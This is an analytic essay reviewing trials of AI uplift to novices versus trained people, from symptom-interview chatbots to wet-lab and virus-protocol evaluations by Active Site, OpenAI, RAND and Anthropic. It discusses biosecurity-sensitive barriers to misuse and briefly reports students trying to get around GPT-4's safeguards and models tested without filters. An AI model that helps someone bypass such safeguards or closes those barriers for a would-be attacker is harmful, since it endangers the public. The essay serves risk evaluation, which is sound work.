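A model could make up for a poor description by interviewing the user, as a doctor does. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google with 13,917 Fitbit users who described their own symptoms. They randomly assigned each user to one of five chatbots. One let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked for more information before settling on a diagnosis. The researchers measured accuracy by checking whether the chatbot's five best guesses included the diagnosis the user had received from a healthcare provider.

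The four interviewing chatbots were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Two of them used the standard questions that medical students learn and were accurate 77.5% of the time. The other two made up their own questions and were accurate 72.1% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So a simple checklist may be enough to get a much better description from an untrained person.

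That is encouraging for novices, or worrying if the novice wants to cause harm. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what users concluded from it, so their study covers only the first of the two problems that Bean and colleagues found. The interview also worked because patients can answer questions such as where it hurts and when it started. A novice who is asked whether a cell culture looks healthy may not know, and may give a confident wrong answer that makes the diagnosis worse.

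Models don't reliably interview people unless told to. When Hua and colleagues added a short instruction to ask the most important questions first, the models gave advice too early in none of the runs, down from 9 in 12. The instruction did less to make the models ask the right questions. In the vomiting case, even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply.

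A novice could write a similar instruction, and novices who have used AI a lot might think of it. This kind of skill has little to do with biology, and it could narrow the gap between novices and trained people in describing faults. Newer models that handle badly worded questions better could also narrow it.

### Doctors who gained little from good advice

The first well-known trial found that doctors do not get much more out of a model than the public does, though they should if describing a problem and judging the answer were skills that came with training. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians up to six difficult cases to diagnose in an hour (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders scored each physician's reasoning and final diagnoses without knowing which group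 the physician was in.

Physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated effect was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit is still possible. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Senior physicians gained about half a point from access to it and trainees gained about 3 points, but neither gain was statistically significant, and the groups were too small to compare.

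The physicians in the AI group scored 16 points below the model, although all those whose transcripts survived had used it. They knew the subject, and other clinicians had already summarised the cases, so they did not have to work out which facts to mention. This is a problem for the view that trained people will gain most because they know how to use good advice.

One explanation is under-reliance, where the physicians rejected or ignored correct advice. Another is that they prompted the AI less well than the researchers did, and so got worse advice. Goh and colleagues had refined their prompt over several attempts, while 29 of the 50 physicians used ChatGPT less than once a month or had never used it. Physicians who used it more often gained about 5 points, although this could be chance. Practice with AI would fix poor prompting fairly quickly, but it might not make an expert more willing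 to change their mind.

The previous section's example assumed that a trained person accepts 90% of correct advice, which now looks too high. If they accepted only half, their gain from AI would fall from 28 percentage points to 14. If the novice also accepted only half, as Bean and colleagues' participants roughly did, the novice's gain would fall from 7 points to 4. The trained person would still gain more in this example, mainly because they are much better at carrying out the fix.

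GPT-4 is now an old model, and later trials give a more favourable picture of what doctors can do with AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. This trial used the same model as the diagnosis trial and began at about the same time, so better technology can't explain the different result. The type of task may matter, since doctors can add a model's suggestions to a management plan without giving up a diagnosis they already believe in.

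Other researchers have tried to change how doctors and models work together. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) responds to Goh and colleagues' result with a trial of a customised GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on the diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that recent studies suggest larger benefits when doctors are trained in AI or work with the model collaboratively. If so, the small gain in 2023 partly reflects doctors' inexperience with a new tool. Biologists who use AI every day may already have that experience.

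Doctors also use AI well when they can check its advice immediately. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews trials in which AI helped doctors find abnormalities in images. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, AI raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. In a colonoscopy trial, doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8% of patients with AI, compared with 40.4% without it. During a colonoscopy, the software marks a spot on the screen and the doctor looks at it. Advice about a failed experiment is rarely so easy to check, because the only real test may be to run the experiment again.

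### When the model is wrong

Over-reliance is the opposite mistake, accepting wrong advice. Experience seems to protect against it only partly. Sánchez describes an experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms after seeing an AI system's suggestion. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%.

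Smaller and less direct studies had similar findings. In a simulation with radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more training greatly reduced the odds of following a wrong AI estimate (odds ratio 0.09). The sample was small, so the true effect could be much weaker. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees are more likely to agree with wrong output. It also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check, and that having the AI explain its reasoning does not consistently help.

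Trained biologists may therefore reject more bad advice than novices do, but they also start with more correct diagnoses that bad advice could lead them to abandon. In the invented example, if the trained person were as bad as the novice at rejecting wrong advice, their success rate with AI would fall by nearly 7 points. If the novice were as good at it as the trained person, the novice's success rate would rise by only about half a point.

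Training may also protect people only in areas they know well. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, tested this with "mirror bacteria", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. A technical report on their dangers was about to be published, so neither the models nor the participants could have read it. Esvelt asked 12 people with graduate training in biology to predict what would happen if someone released such a bacterium. Ten could use Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the web for an hour, and two could use only the web.

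The people with AI averaged 28.5 out of 100, and the two with only the web averaged 43.5. A 2010 magazine article on the subject, graded the same way, scored 36. The model often told participants that the bacteria couldn't grow, and most of them seem to have believed it. With only two people in the web-only group, the experiment can't show that AI made anyone do worse, but AI didn't help much.

Esvelt, who had helped write the technical report, then questioned the same model. He tried not to give away answers. He mainly asked it for examples and told it to reconsider its claims, whether or not they were right. After 15 minutes, the model's own summary scored 80.2. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, scored about 5 with the same kind of prompting, so skilful questions helped only when the model was capable enough to answer them.

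Esvelt concedes that he may have unintentionally given Sonnet hints, and he knew which tangents to avoid. Still, the gap between 28.5 and 80.2 is large, and all the participants would count as trained people. They lacked knowledge of this particular problem. A trained person who troubleshoots outside their speciality may therefore be closer to a novice than their qualifications suggest. Any measurement of differential uplift could then depend on how closely the task matches the trained group's experience.

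Esvelt also asked the model to reconsider every claim. A novice could do this without knowing any biology, but may need that knowledge to recognise which of the second answers are better.

More knowledge doesn't always produce a better prompt. In the second part of their study, Lee and colleagues had AI agents (models that can run software and carry out several steps by themselves) operate two biological design programs. They wrote several versions of each prompt, adding more biological detail each time to imitate users with more knowledge. The extra detail generally helped the agents redesign a harmless fluorescent protein. It did not reliably help on the other tasks, and many models appeared to do worse with it on one of them.

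Lee and colleagues think this happened because the extra detail had little to do with what was going wrong. The agents often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes in running the software on their own, and more facts about the protein fixed neither problem. The researchers conclude that even someone with deep biological knowledge may be unable to predict what an agent needs to be told. The study tested only prompts, and a human expert could have watched an agent fail and changed the instructions. Still, it suggests that a biologist's advantage in describing a problem depends on the problem being biological. On a task like this one, a programmer who knew no biology might have helped the agent more.

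## Carrying out the fix in a laboratory

In the invented example, a novice had a 30% chance of carrying out a correct fix and a trained person had a 90% chance. Nobody has measured these two numbers for the same repair. The largest study of how often novices complete real laboratory work with and without AI is the trial by Hong and colleagues. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran it in the summer of 2025.

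### Eight weeks at the bench

Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. People with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques could not take part. Most participants were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use both AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

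The AI group could switch between current models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous biology questions, so blocked answers probably don't explain the results.

Participants used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that resemble parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, learn to use the equipment and correct their own mistakes. They could try as often as they liked but could not ask another person for help. The trial therefore tested every stage of a repair together, from noticing a fault to fixing it, rather than manual skill alone.

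Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA) and virus production (getting cells to make a harmless virus). Scientists judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Difference in points | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
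| Micropipetting (measuring tiny volumes of liquid) | 82% | 78% | +4 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | +14 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | −3 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | +6 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | +4 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The AI group did slightly worse than the internet-only group on the main measure, which was completing all three core tasks. It did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was cell culture (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who met the trial's attendance requirement, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, a significant difference. This is weaker evidence than the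 comparison of all participants, because the people who stayed in each group may differ in other ways. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, which makes a chance finding more likely.

Novices with AI needed fewer attempts at some tasks. The median for cell culture was three attempts with AI and four without, and for micropipetting it was five with AI and eight without. So AI seems to have saved some trial and error on the simpler skills, even where most people would have succeeded eventually without it.

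Few people finished the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At that ratio, if 12% of novices would succeed without AI, about 17% would succeed with it. They estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

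AI made novices' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test more than five times as high, but the combined estimate still suggests that even a threefold improvement on a typical laboratory task is unlikely, at least with the models of mid-2025.

### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core sequence, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, AI would have appeared to help slightly.

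The trial could easily have missed an effect that a safety team would care about. Statistical power is a study's chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80% or 90%. This trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

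The study was better at ruling out a very large effect. The 95% interval for the difference in completing the core sequence runs from 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. Most of the specialists and forecasters surveyed beforehand had expected a gain of more than 7 points.

If the novices' true gain on the whole sequence was at most 7 percentage points, trained people would need to gain only 8 points to improve more than novices by that measure. Nobody has run a comparable trial with trained people, so it isn't known whether they would gain that much. They might finish so often without AI that they have little room to improve.

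The results for individual tasks also suggest that the few successes came from unusually capable novices. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so completing the core sequence meant succeeding at both cloning and virus production. If success at one were unrelated to success at the other, about two people in each group would have managed both, but four did in one group and five in the other. These numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with the finding that people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were considerably more likely to succeed at cell culture. Participants averaged about 115 on that test, compared with 100 for the general population, so less able novices might do worse.

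### Getting further without finishing

The AI group's lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps within a task are cumulative. Anyone who reaches the fourth step has also passed the first three, so one extra person who gets started can put a group ahead at several steps. In a separate analysis based on how far each person got, the estimated probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

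AI's clearest benefit was helping people get started. On the cloning task, the AI group submitted its first request for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

The AI group fell behind only at the last step of cloning. Of the 22 people in that group who produced at least one acceptable piece of assembled DNA, only 12 completed the task, compared with 14 of 18 in the internet-only group. This could be chance, or AI may have helped less able people through the early steps, after which they got stuck. Either way, we can't assume that everyone who gets further with AI would finish if they had a few more weeks.

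### Did previous experience make a difference?

Hong and colleagues tested whether the effect of AI depended on a novice's previous biology experience and found no sign that it did (P = 0.27). This result can't settle who gains more, although at first sight it comes closest to a direct answer.

The range of experience was too narrow to compare experts with novices. Participants rated their experience on a survey scored from 0 to 30, and the median was 3 in the internet-only group and 4 in the AI group. For cell culture, the median was 0 out of 6 in both groups. The trial had excluded anyone with more than two weeks' practice, which would have ruled out graduate students and working technicians, so the test compared people with almost no experience to people with slightly more.

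People who reported more experience in the survey also did no better at cell culture overall (odds ratio 1.02). If these differences in experience were too small to affect success, they were probably too small to affect how much AI helped.

Even within this range, the estimate is imprecise. It suggests that AI's effect on the odds of success was about a third smaller for each standard deviation of extra experience, so the least experienced people would have gained most. But the interval runs from an effect two-thirds smaller to one about a third larger. The test also covered only cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks, where experience might have mattered more.

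The trial also found no clear sign that experience with AI made a difference, though it might matter as much as experience with biology. People who used AI more heavily or uploaded more images did not do significantly better at cell culture. But heavy use isn't necessarily skilled use, and people may send more messages because they are stuck. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said the field still lacks good data on whether AI makes the biggest difference for experienced biologists or for "AI power users".

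In an article for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the other senior author, Luca Righetti, also argues that a trial like this measures both what a model can do and how well participants use it. Many participants may be slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture can be the easiest way for a beginner to describe a fault. A determined person with several months might learn to use the models better than these students did.

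### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Hong and colleagues suggest that AI did so much better on written tests because specialists write the questions, whereas a novice may not know what to ask next or notice that an answer is wrong or incomplete.

Some evidence fits this. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to think AI was less helpful, while the internet-only group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Torres told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". But the trial had no group of experts, so it couldn't test whether training would have solved the problem.

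Another explanation is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, which is hard to teach through text. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This makes sense for skills such as keeping a sample sterile, which are easier to copy than to describe.

But the need for hands-on skill doesn't by itself explain where AI helped. AI seemed to help most with cell culture, which depends heavily on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half of the internet-only group managed that task without AI or a teacher. AI helped least with cloning, which begins with choosing which pieces of DNA to join, a problem someone could solve at a desk.

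In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out what had gone wrong. In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people requested materials for cloning and 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. So 44 people seemed to have known what to do but failed to do it.

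Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of these people had requested both correct and incorrect pieces of DNA and had then used the wrong ones. Only 33 people had used the right pieces in their final attempt, and 4 of those had chosen a method that could not work. That left 29 with a workable plan, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded. So 27 of the 44 apparent failures of technique were people whose plan could not have worked.

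The 41% probably overstates novices' practical skill. People who chose the right plan may have been more able or more careful than the others, who might have failed more often even with a correct plan. People can also choose a wrong plan because they misread or ignore good advice. The figures cover only the AI group, so they don't show how much of the problem would have occurred without AI.

Still, they allow a comparison of the two obstacles. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. If the 29 people who did have a workable plan had all used perfect technique, 29 would have completed it. Either change would have at least doubled the number of successes, so the results support both blaming the models and blaming the novices' inexperience at the bench.

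The analysis also supports part of Hong and colleagues' explanation. The models often gave wrong advice, and many novices spent laboratory time on plans that could not work. A trained biologist would probably have caught some of these mistakes before starting. Failing to catch them is a problem of judgement, but people sometimes mistake it for a lack of manual skill because both lead to failed experiments.

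Better models reduce the need for that judgement. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that the mid-2025 models were much worse at handling poorly written prompts. They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. This is reasonable, but correct advice from a model doesn't show that a novice will follow it and make the experiment work.

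Better handling of poor prompts should help novices more than trained people, who write fewer of them. In the invented example, raising the novice's chance of describing the fault well enough from 50% to 70% would increase the novice's gain from 7 points to about 11. The trained person would still gain much more, because the novice would carry out the fix successfully only 30% of the time. Also raising that chance to 41%, the rate Rodriguez and colleagues found for cloning, would bring the novice's gain to about 15 points.

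### Other evidence from laboratories

A much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States is slightly more encouraging about AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot in which ten employees with no laboratory experience had to get bacteria to take up a gene and produce a protein, which takes about three days. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

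On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without completed the work. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. A chemical test confirmed the protein in samples from three people with AI and two without. With groups this small, one person's performance could change the result. Staff also gave hints to participants who got stuck, which probably improved the internet-only group's results.

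AI seems to have made more difference to the first attempt than to the final total, as it did for cell culture in the larger trial. This would matter more to someone short of time or material than to someone who can keep trying.

The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw people do. An early version used a ChatGPT model with vision and voice, which the researchers thought would suit untrained people. The volunteers found it distracting and mostly went back to reading text. The model also gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. A person who knew the equipment would have ignored this, but it confused the novices. The version with o1 seemed to solve the problem, although users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

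The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) reported more dramatic results in December 2025, saying that novices with AI "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute also found that models were much more helpful than doctoral-level experts for troubleshooting experiments, and that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for producing a virus as those with only the internet.

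This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Active Site trial. Some of Hong and colleagues' novices succeeded at hard tasks too, including five who completed the whole core sequence without AI. Saying that novices "can succeed" with AI leaves out how much more often they succeed with it than without it, which is the important question. A fivefold improvement in planning could also lead to a much smaller improvement in finished experiments if most people with a good plan still fail in the lab.

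The troubleshooting finding is harder to reconcile with the view that novices can't use good advice. If a beginner does better with a model's help than with an expert's, the model must be getting enough information to work with. The model may help more because it is always available and will answer any number of basic questions. But the experts could only send advice, and the comparison would be more informative if they had been able to examine the sample at the bench, as a colleague could.

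Active Site planned a follow-up trial for later in 2026. New results could quickly make the first trial out of date, but such trials are slow. Righetti writes for METR that the first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that companies released four new leading models while it was running. He argues that researchers should start piloting trials with expert teams now, and that these will be even harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

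### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People who study biological risk disagree about how much a lack of practical know-how holds novices back. If that know-how takes years to acquire, a perfect diagnosis will help trained people much more than novices. If novices can learn most of it in weeks, trained people's advantage in the laboratory could disappear fairly quickly.

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that the need for hands-on skill is a serious barrier. Instructions for most techniques have been available for decades, but biologists learn to carry them out by watching someone experienced and failing repeatedly under supervision. A protocol may call for gentle handling, but how gentle depends on the sample, the equipment and how long the sample has been sitting out. Experienced people also know the quirks of their own machines and can often tell that a culture is contaminated before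 they see anything wrong under a microscope. A beginner working alone could fail for weeks without finding out why.

That last point matters most for troubleshooting, because someone who hasn't noticed contamination won't ask a model about it. By the time a long procedure fails, there may also be no evidence left of which step went wrong.

Olvera's main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to spread anthrax in the 1990s. It had about $1 billion and a team that included doctors and microbiologists, but the attempt harmed nobody. Olvera thinks the specialists failed because they had no experience with the particular steps involved.

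The example shows that money and general training are not enough, but it is less clear whether it also shows a lack of tacit knowledge. Several of the mistakes Olvera describes were failures to know or check something that a good adviser could have put in writing. If so, the cult's trained members might have gained a great deal from a model that was good at troubleshooting.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor who has interviewed people from Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that a user who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. Rodriguez and colleagues' findings suggest this was often true in 2025. But the objection gets weaker as models make fewer mistakes, and it can't explain failures by people who got good advice.

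The opposite case comes from scientists at SecureBio with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty, and that treating them as one barrier makes it look higher than it is. They estimate how long a beginner needs to acquire each:

| Skill | Time to learn |
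|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a protocol in the right order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the skills at the bottom of this list are real barriers, but they argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, which many people learn. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students enter an international competition in engineering living things each year. Training materials are easy to find, and many procedures still work even if the person makes a few mistakes.

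The student numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Most students learn with a teacher, a working laboratory and colleagues who have done the task before, which is how Olvera says people acquire tacit knowledge. Data on people who had no teacher would better show whether someone can learn alone.

Hong and colleagues' internet-only group comes close to that test. Olvera uses pipetting to show how hard even the simplest laboratory skill is, saying that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts. In the trial, 78% of novices without AI or a teacher met a demanding accuracy standard, typically after eight attempts. More than half also learned to keep cells alive and growing, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. These results favour Jia and colleagues' view of basic skills.

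The results on the harder tasks favour Olvera. After eight weeks, 82% of the internet-only group had not completed cloning and 88% had not produced the virus. The trial had also removed some of the difficulties that a lone novice would face. Participants didn't have to obtain equipment or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks instead of carrying one product through to the end. The researchers also simplified the cloning and measured pipetting accuracy with a dye, which is far easier to handle than a fragile biological sample.

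On the other hand, participants could work on the tasks for only four hours a day and were not allowed to study at home. Eight weeks is also within the time that Jia and colleagues think some of these skills require. Both groups might have many more successes in a six-month trial, and it isn't obvious whether AI's contribution would then be larger or smaller.

Part of the disagreement is about which skill matters. Models score well on the kind of problem at the bottom of Jia and colleagues' list, unusual failures that take a biologist years to learn to diagnose. If novices can learn the manual skills in a few months, a model that supplies the diagnosis might give them most of what they lack. But the model will be much less useful to them if unusual failures are hard to diagnose mainly because they are hard to see.

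Cloning offers a small test of this. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed. It would help to know whether they failed because of clumsy technique, a missed warning sign or another piece of bad advice, since a better model could correct only the last two, and only if the novice gave it enough information.

### Letting a robot do the handling

Automation could make this dispute less important. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot that moves liquids between containers. The robot successfully assembled DNA in all three experiments, and sequencing confirmed the products. This is the same general kind of work as the cloning task that most novices in the Active Site trial failed.

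The model's first drafts often contained programming errors, such as the wrong name for a piece of equipment, but it consistently fixed them in one try when given the robot's error message. This troubleshooting was easy because the message identified the fault. A failed cell culture doesn't produce an error message, so a robot solves a novice's troubleshooting problem only when the mistake is in the robot's instructions. If the robot puts the liquid in the right place and the experiment still fails, someone has to work out why.

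Three runs of one procedure can't show how reliable such a system would be, and specialists had chosen the experiment. Olvera accepts that automation could eventually replace much of the practical skill, but notes that today's automated laboratories need expert calibration for each new kind of work. For now, the people best able to use robots with AI are mostly those who already have training and a well-equipped laboratory. If a beginner could send an experiment to a robot and get a useful account of what went wrong, novices would gain more than trained people, because they lack more of the manual skill that the robot would replace.

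## Trained biologists with AI

Researchers have tested trained biologists with AI mostly on written tasks. One of the earliest studies still comes closest to directly comparing trained biologists with less trained people, because both groups did the same tasks and half of each group had access to a model.

### Experts and students on the same tasks

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five written tasks about creating a biological threat, spending 20 to 30 minutes on each. Specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used AI.

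| Average gain from GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (whether the answer included the key steps) | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out) | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The experts gained more on both measures, but none of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without that correction.

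The differential uplift in accuracy was 0.63 points, and it is less certain than either group's gain because it combines the uncertainty in both. Each of the four groups had only 25 people. If people's average scores had a standard deviation (a measure of how far people differ) of 1.5 points, which is an invented figure, the 95% interval would be about 0 to 1.7 points for the experts' gain and about −0.5 to 1.8 for the differential uplift. The students' true gain might therefore have been larger than the experts'. With the same standard deviation, a study would need roughly 700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.63 points.

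The study's two groups also used different models, a problem that more participants would not have fixed. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some time trying to get around its safeguards. Refusals or technical errors appeared in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The difference in models could explain some or all of the experts' larger gain.

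Other differences may have favoured the students. About half of them used language models every day, while very few of the experts did. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, which narrowed the gap in training between the two groups. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from the comparison.

The study is better evidence that GPT-4 didn't help either group much. It also found no sign that the model saved time. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it. This suggests that, for written tasks, even this old model could replace some training.

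### Mixed teams in the RAND study

In the same month, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported a study for RAND in which twelve teams of three each planned a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the work over seven weeks. RAND aimed to give every team a strategist, someone with experience in biology, and someone who knew language models. Eight teams could use one of two models from summer 2023, and four had only the internet.

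Eight specialists in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9. Teams with AI averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.64). The published statistics imply a 95% interval for the effect of AI from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Twelve teams were too few to show that language models do not increase the risk of such an attack, particularly as one of the two models refused many of the detailed questions and its users went back to Google. Walsh (2024) nevertheless wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that RAND had concluded that they do not.

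Since each team mixed several kinds of skill, the main comparison can't show who gained more. Mouton and colleagues also recruited three extra teams with less balanced backgrounds and gave them all AI. Two of these teams had relevant operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, while the mixed teams that used the same models on the same scenario scored 2.37 and 3.24. Even with AI, these two teams did not match the mixed ones, but no team like them worked without AI, and such a team might have scored even lower.

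The third extra team was very experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations. It scored 5.24, the best result of all 15 teams. Only four specialists graded its plan, and the plan did not go through the group discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Even so, the team did surprisingly well for non-biologists. After examining its conversations, the researchers attributed its success on the biological side mainly to careful reading of scientific papers, not to the model.

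Differences between teams therefore mattered more than access to AI. In any small study of uplift, one unusually good team can easily hide a model's effect or create the appearance of one.

### Biologists writing a protocol

Anthropic has run a series of trials with more capable models. In each, biologists with doctoral-level training had to write a complete protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to work with. The consultancy Deloitte designed the original trial and its marking scheme. The scheme awards points for detail and checks for 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably ruin the procedure.

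In November 2025, Anthropic published results for three models in the system card (the safety report released with a model) for Claude Opus 4.5. The card gives the score with AI and its ratio to the internet-only score. The other figures below are derived from these two.

| Model | Score with AI | Score with internet only | Gain in points | Ratio of scores | Average critical failures with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
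| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40.3% | 30.5% | 9.8 | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.8% | 27.4% | 22.4 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8% | 33.9% | 32.9 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Biologists using Opus 4.5 scored nearly twice as high as those using only the internet. That ratio is only slightly higher than Opus 4's, but the gain in percentage points is almost 50% larger. The ratio understates the improvement because the internet-only group also did better in the newer trial, in which both groups had four days instead of two. The groups were small, with 10 people using Opus 4.5 and 11 using only the internet.

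In April 2026, Anthropic reported a similar trial for Claude Mythos Preview. Six biologists had only the internet, ten used Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve used Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards. Everyone had 16 hours over three days. The Mythos group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group and averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group. The Opus 4.6 group had more critical failures than the Opus 4.5 group in the earlier trial, even though Opus 4.6 is the newer model. The extra day in the earlier trial may have helped that group, or the difference may be chance.

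The average scores in this trial appear only in a chart, and people have read it differently. The usual reading is 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with only the internet, which is a gain of 27 points and a ratio of 1.7. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, puts the internet-only score at 0.27, which would make the gain 37 points and the ratio 2.4. The internet-only group had six people, so its true average is uncertain by at least the 10 points between the two readings.

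These trials are good evidence that trained biologists can write much better protocols with a recent model. They don't show that biologists gain more than novices, because no novices took part. One result suggests that novices might gain more. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols by itself, using a wider set of tools. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, and their scores fell in the upper half of the range for biologists who had used the model. The biologists' knowledge therefore seems to have added little to what the model could do alone. A novice who handed in the model's protocol might have scored about as well, which would be a larger gain because novices start lower.

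The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study and the doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial also did no better than the model they were using. On written work, capable models may bring everyone to about the same level, so the people who know least would gain most.

Nobody in the Mythos Preview trial wrote a complete protocol. The best protocol had two critical failures, and all but two people made at least four. If success meant having no critical failures, the success rate would be zero with or without AI. The improvement in scores is real, but it reflects partial credit, as when a novice reaches a later step in the laboratory. If failures are independent, someone who averages 4.3 out of 18 has about a 1% chance of making none.

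Someone still has to carry out a written protocol in the laboratory. A trained biologist following a flawed protocol may be more likely than a novice to notice that a step has gone wrong and repair it. Two people who hand in equally good protocols could therefore have very different chances of success. Anthropic notes that there is a large gap between having even a perfect protocol and carrying it out, and that this type of work is difficult for experts too.

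### Specialists and generalists

Anthropic has also collected opinions from more than a dozen specialists who tested Mythos Preview for dangerous abilities. They typically judged that it saved an expert meaningful time. Several independently told Anthropic that the model helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this impression might be partly an illusion, because people find it harder to spot mistakes outside their own field.

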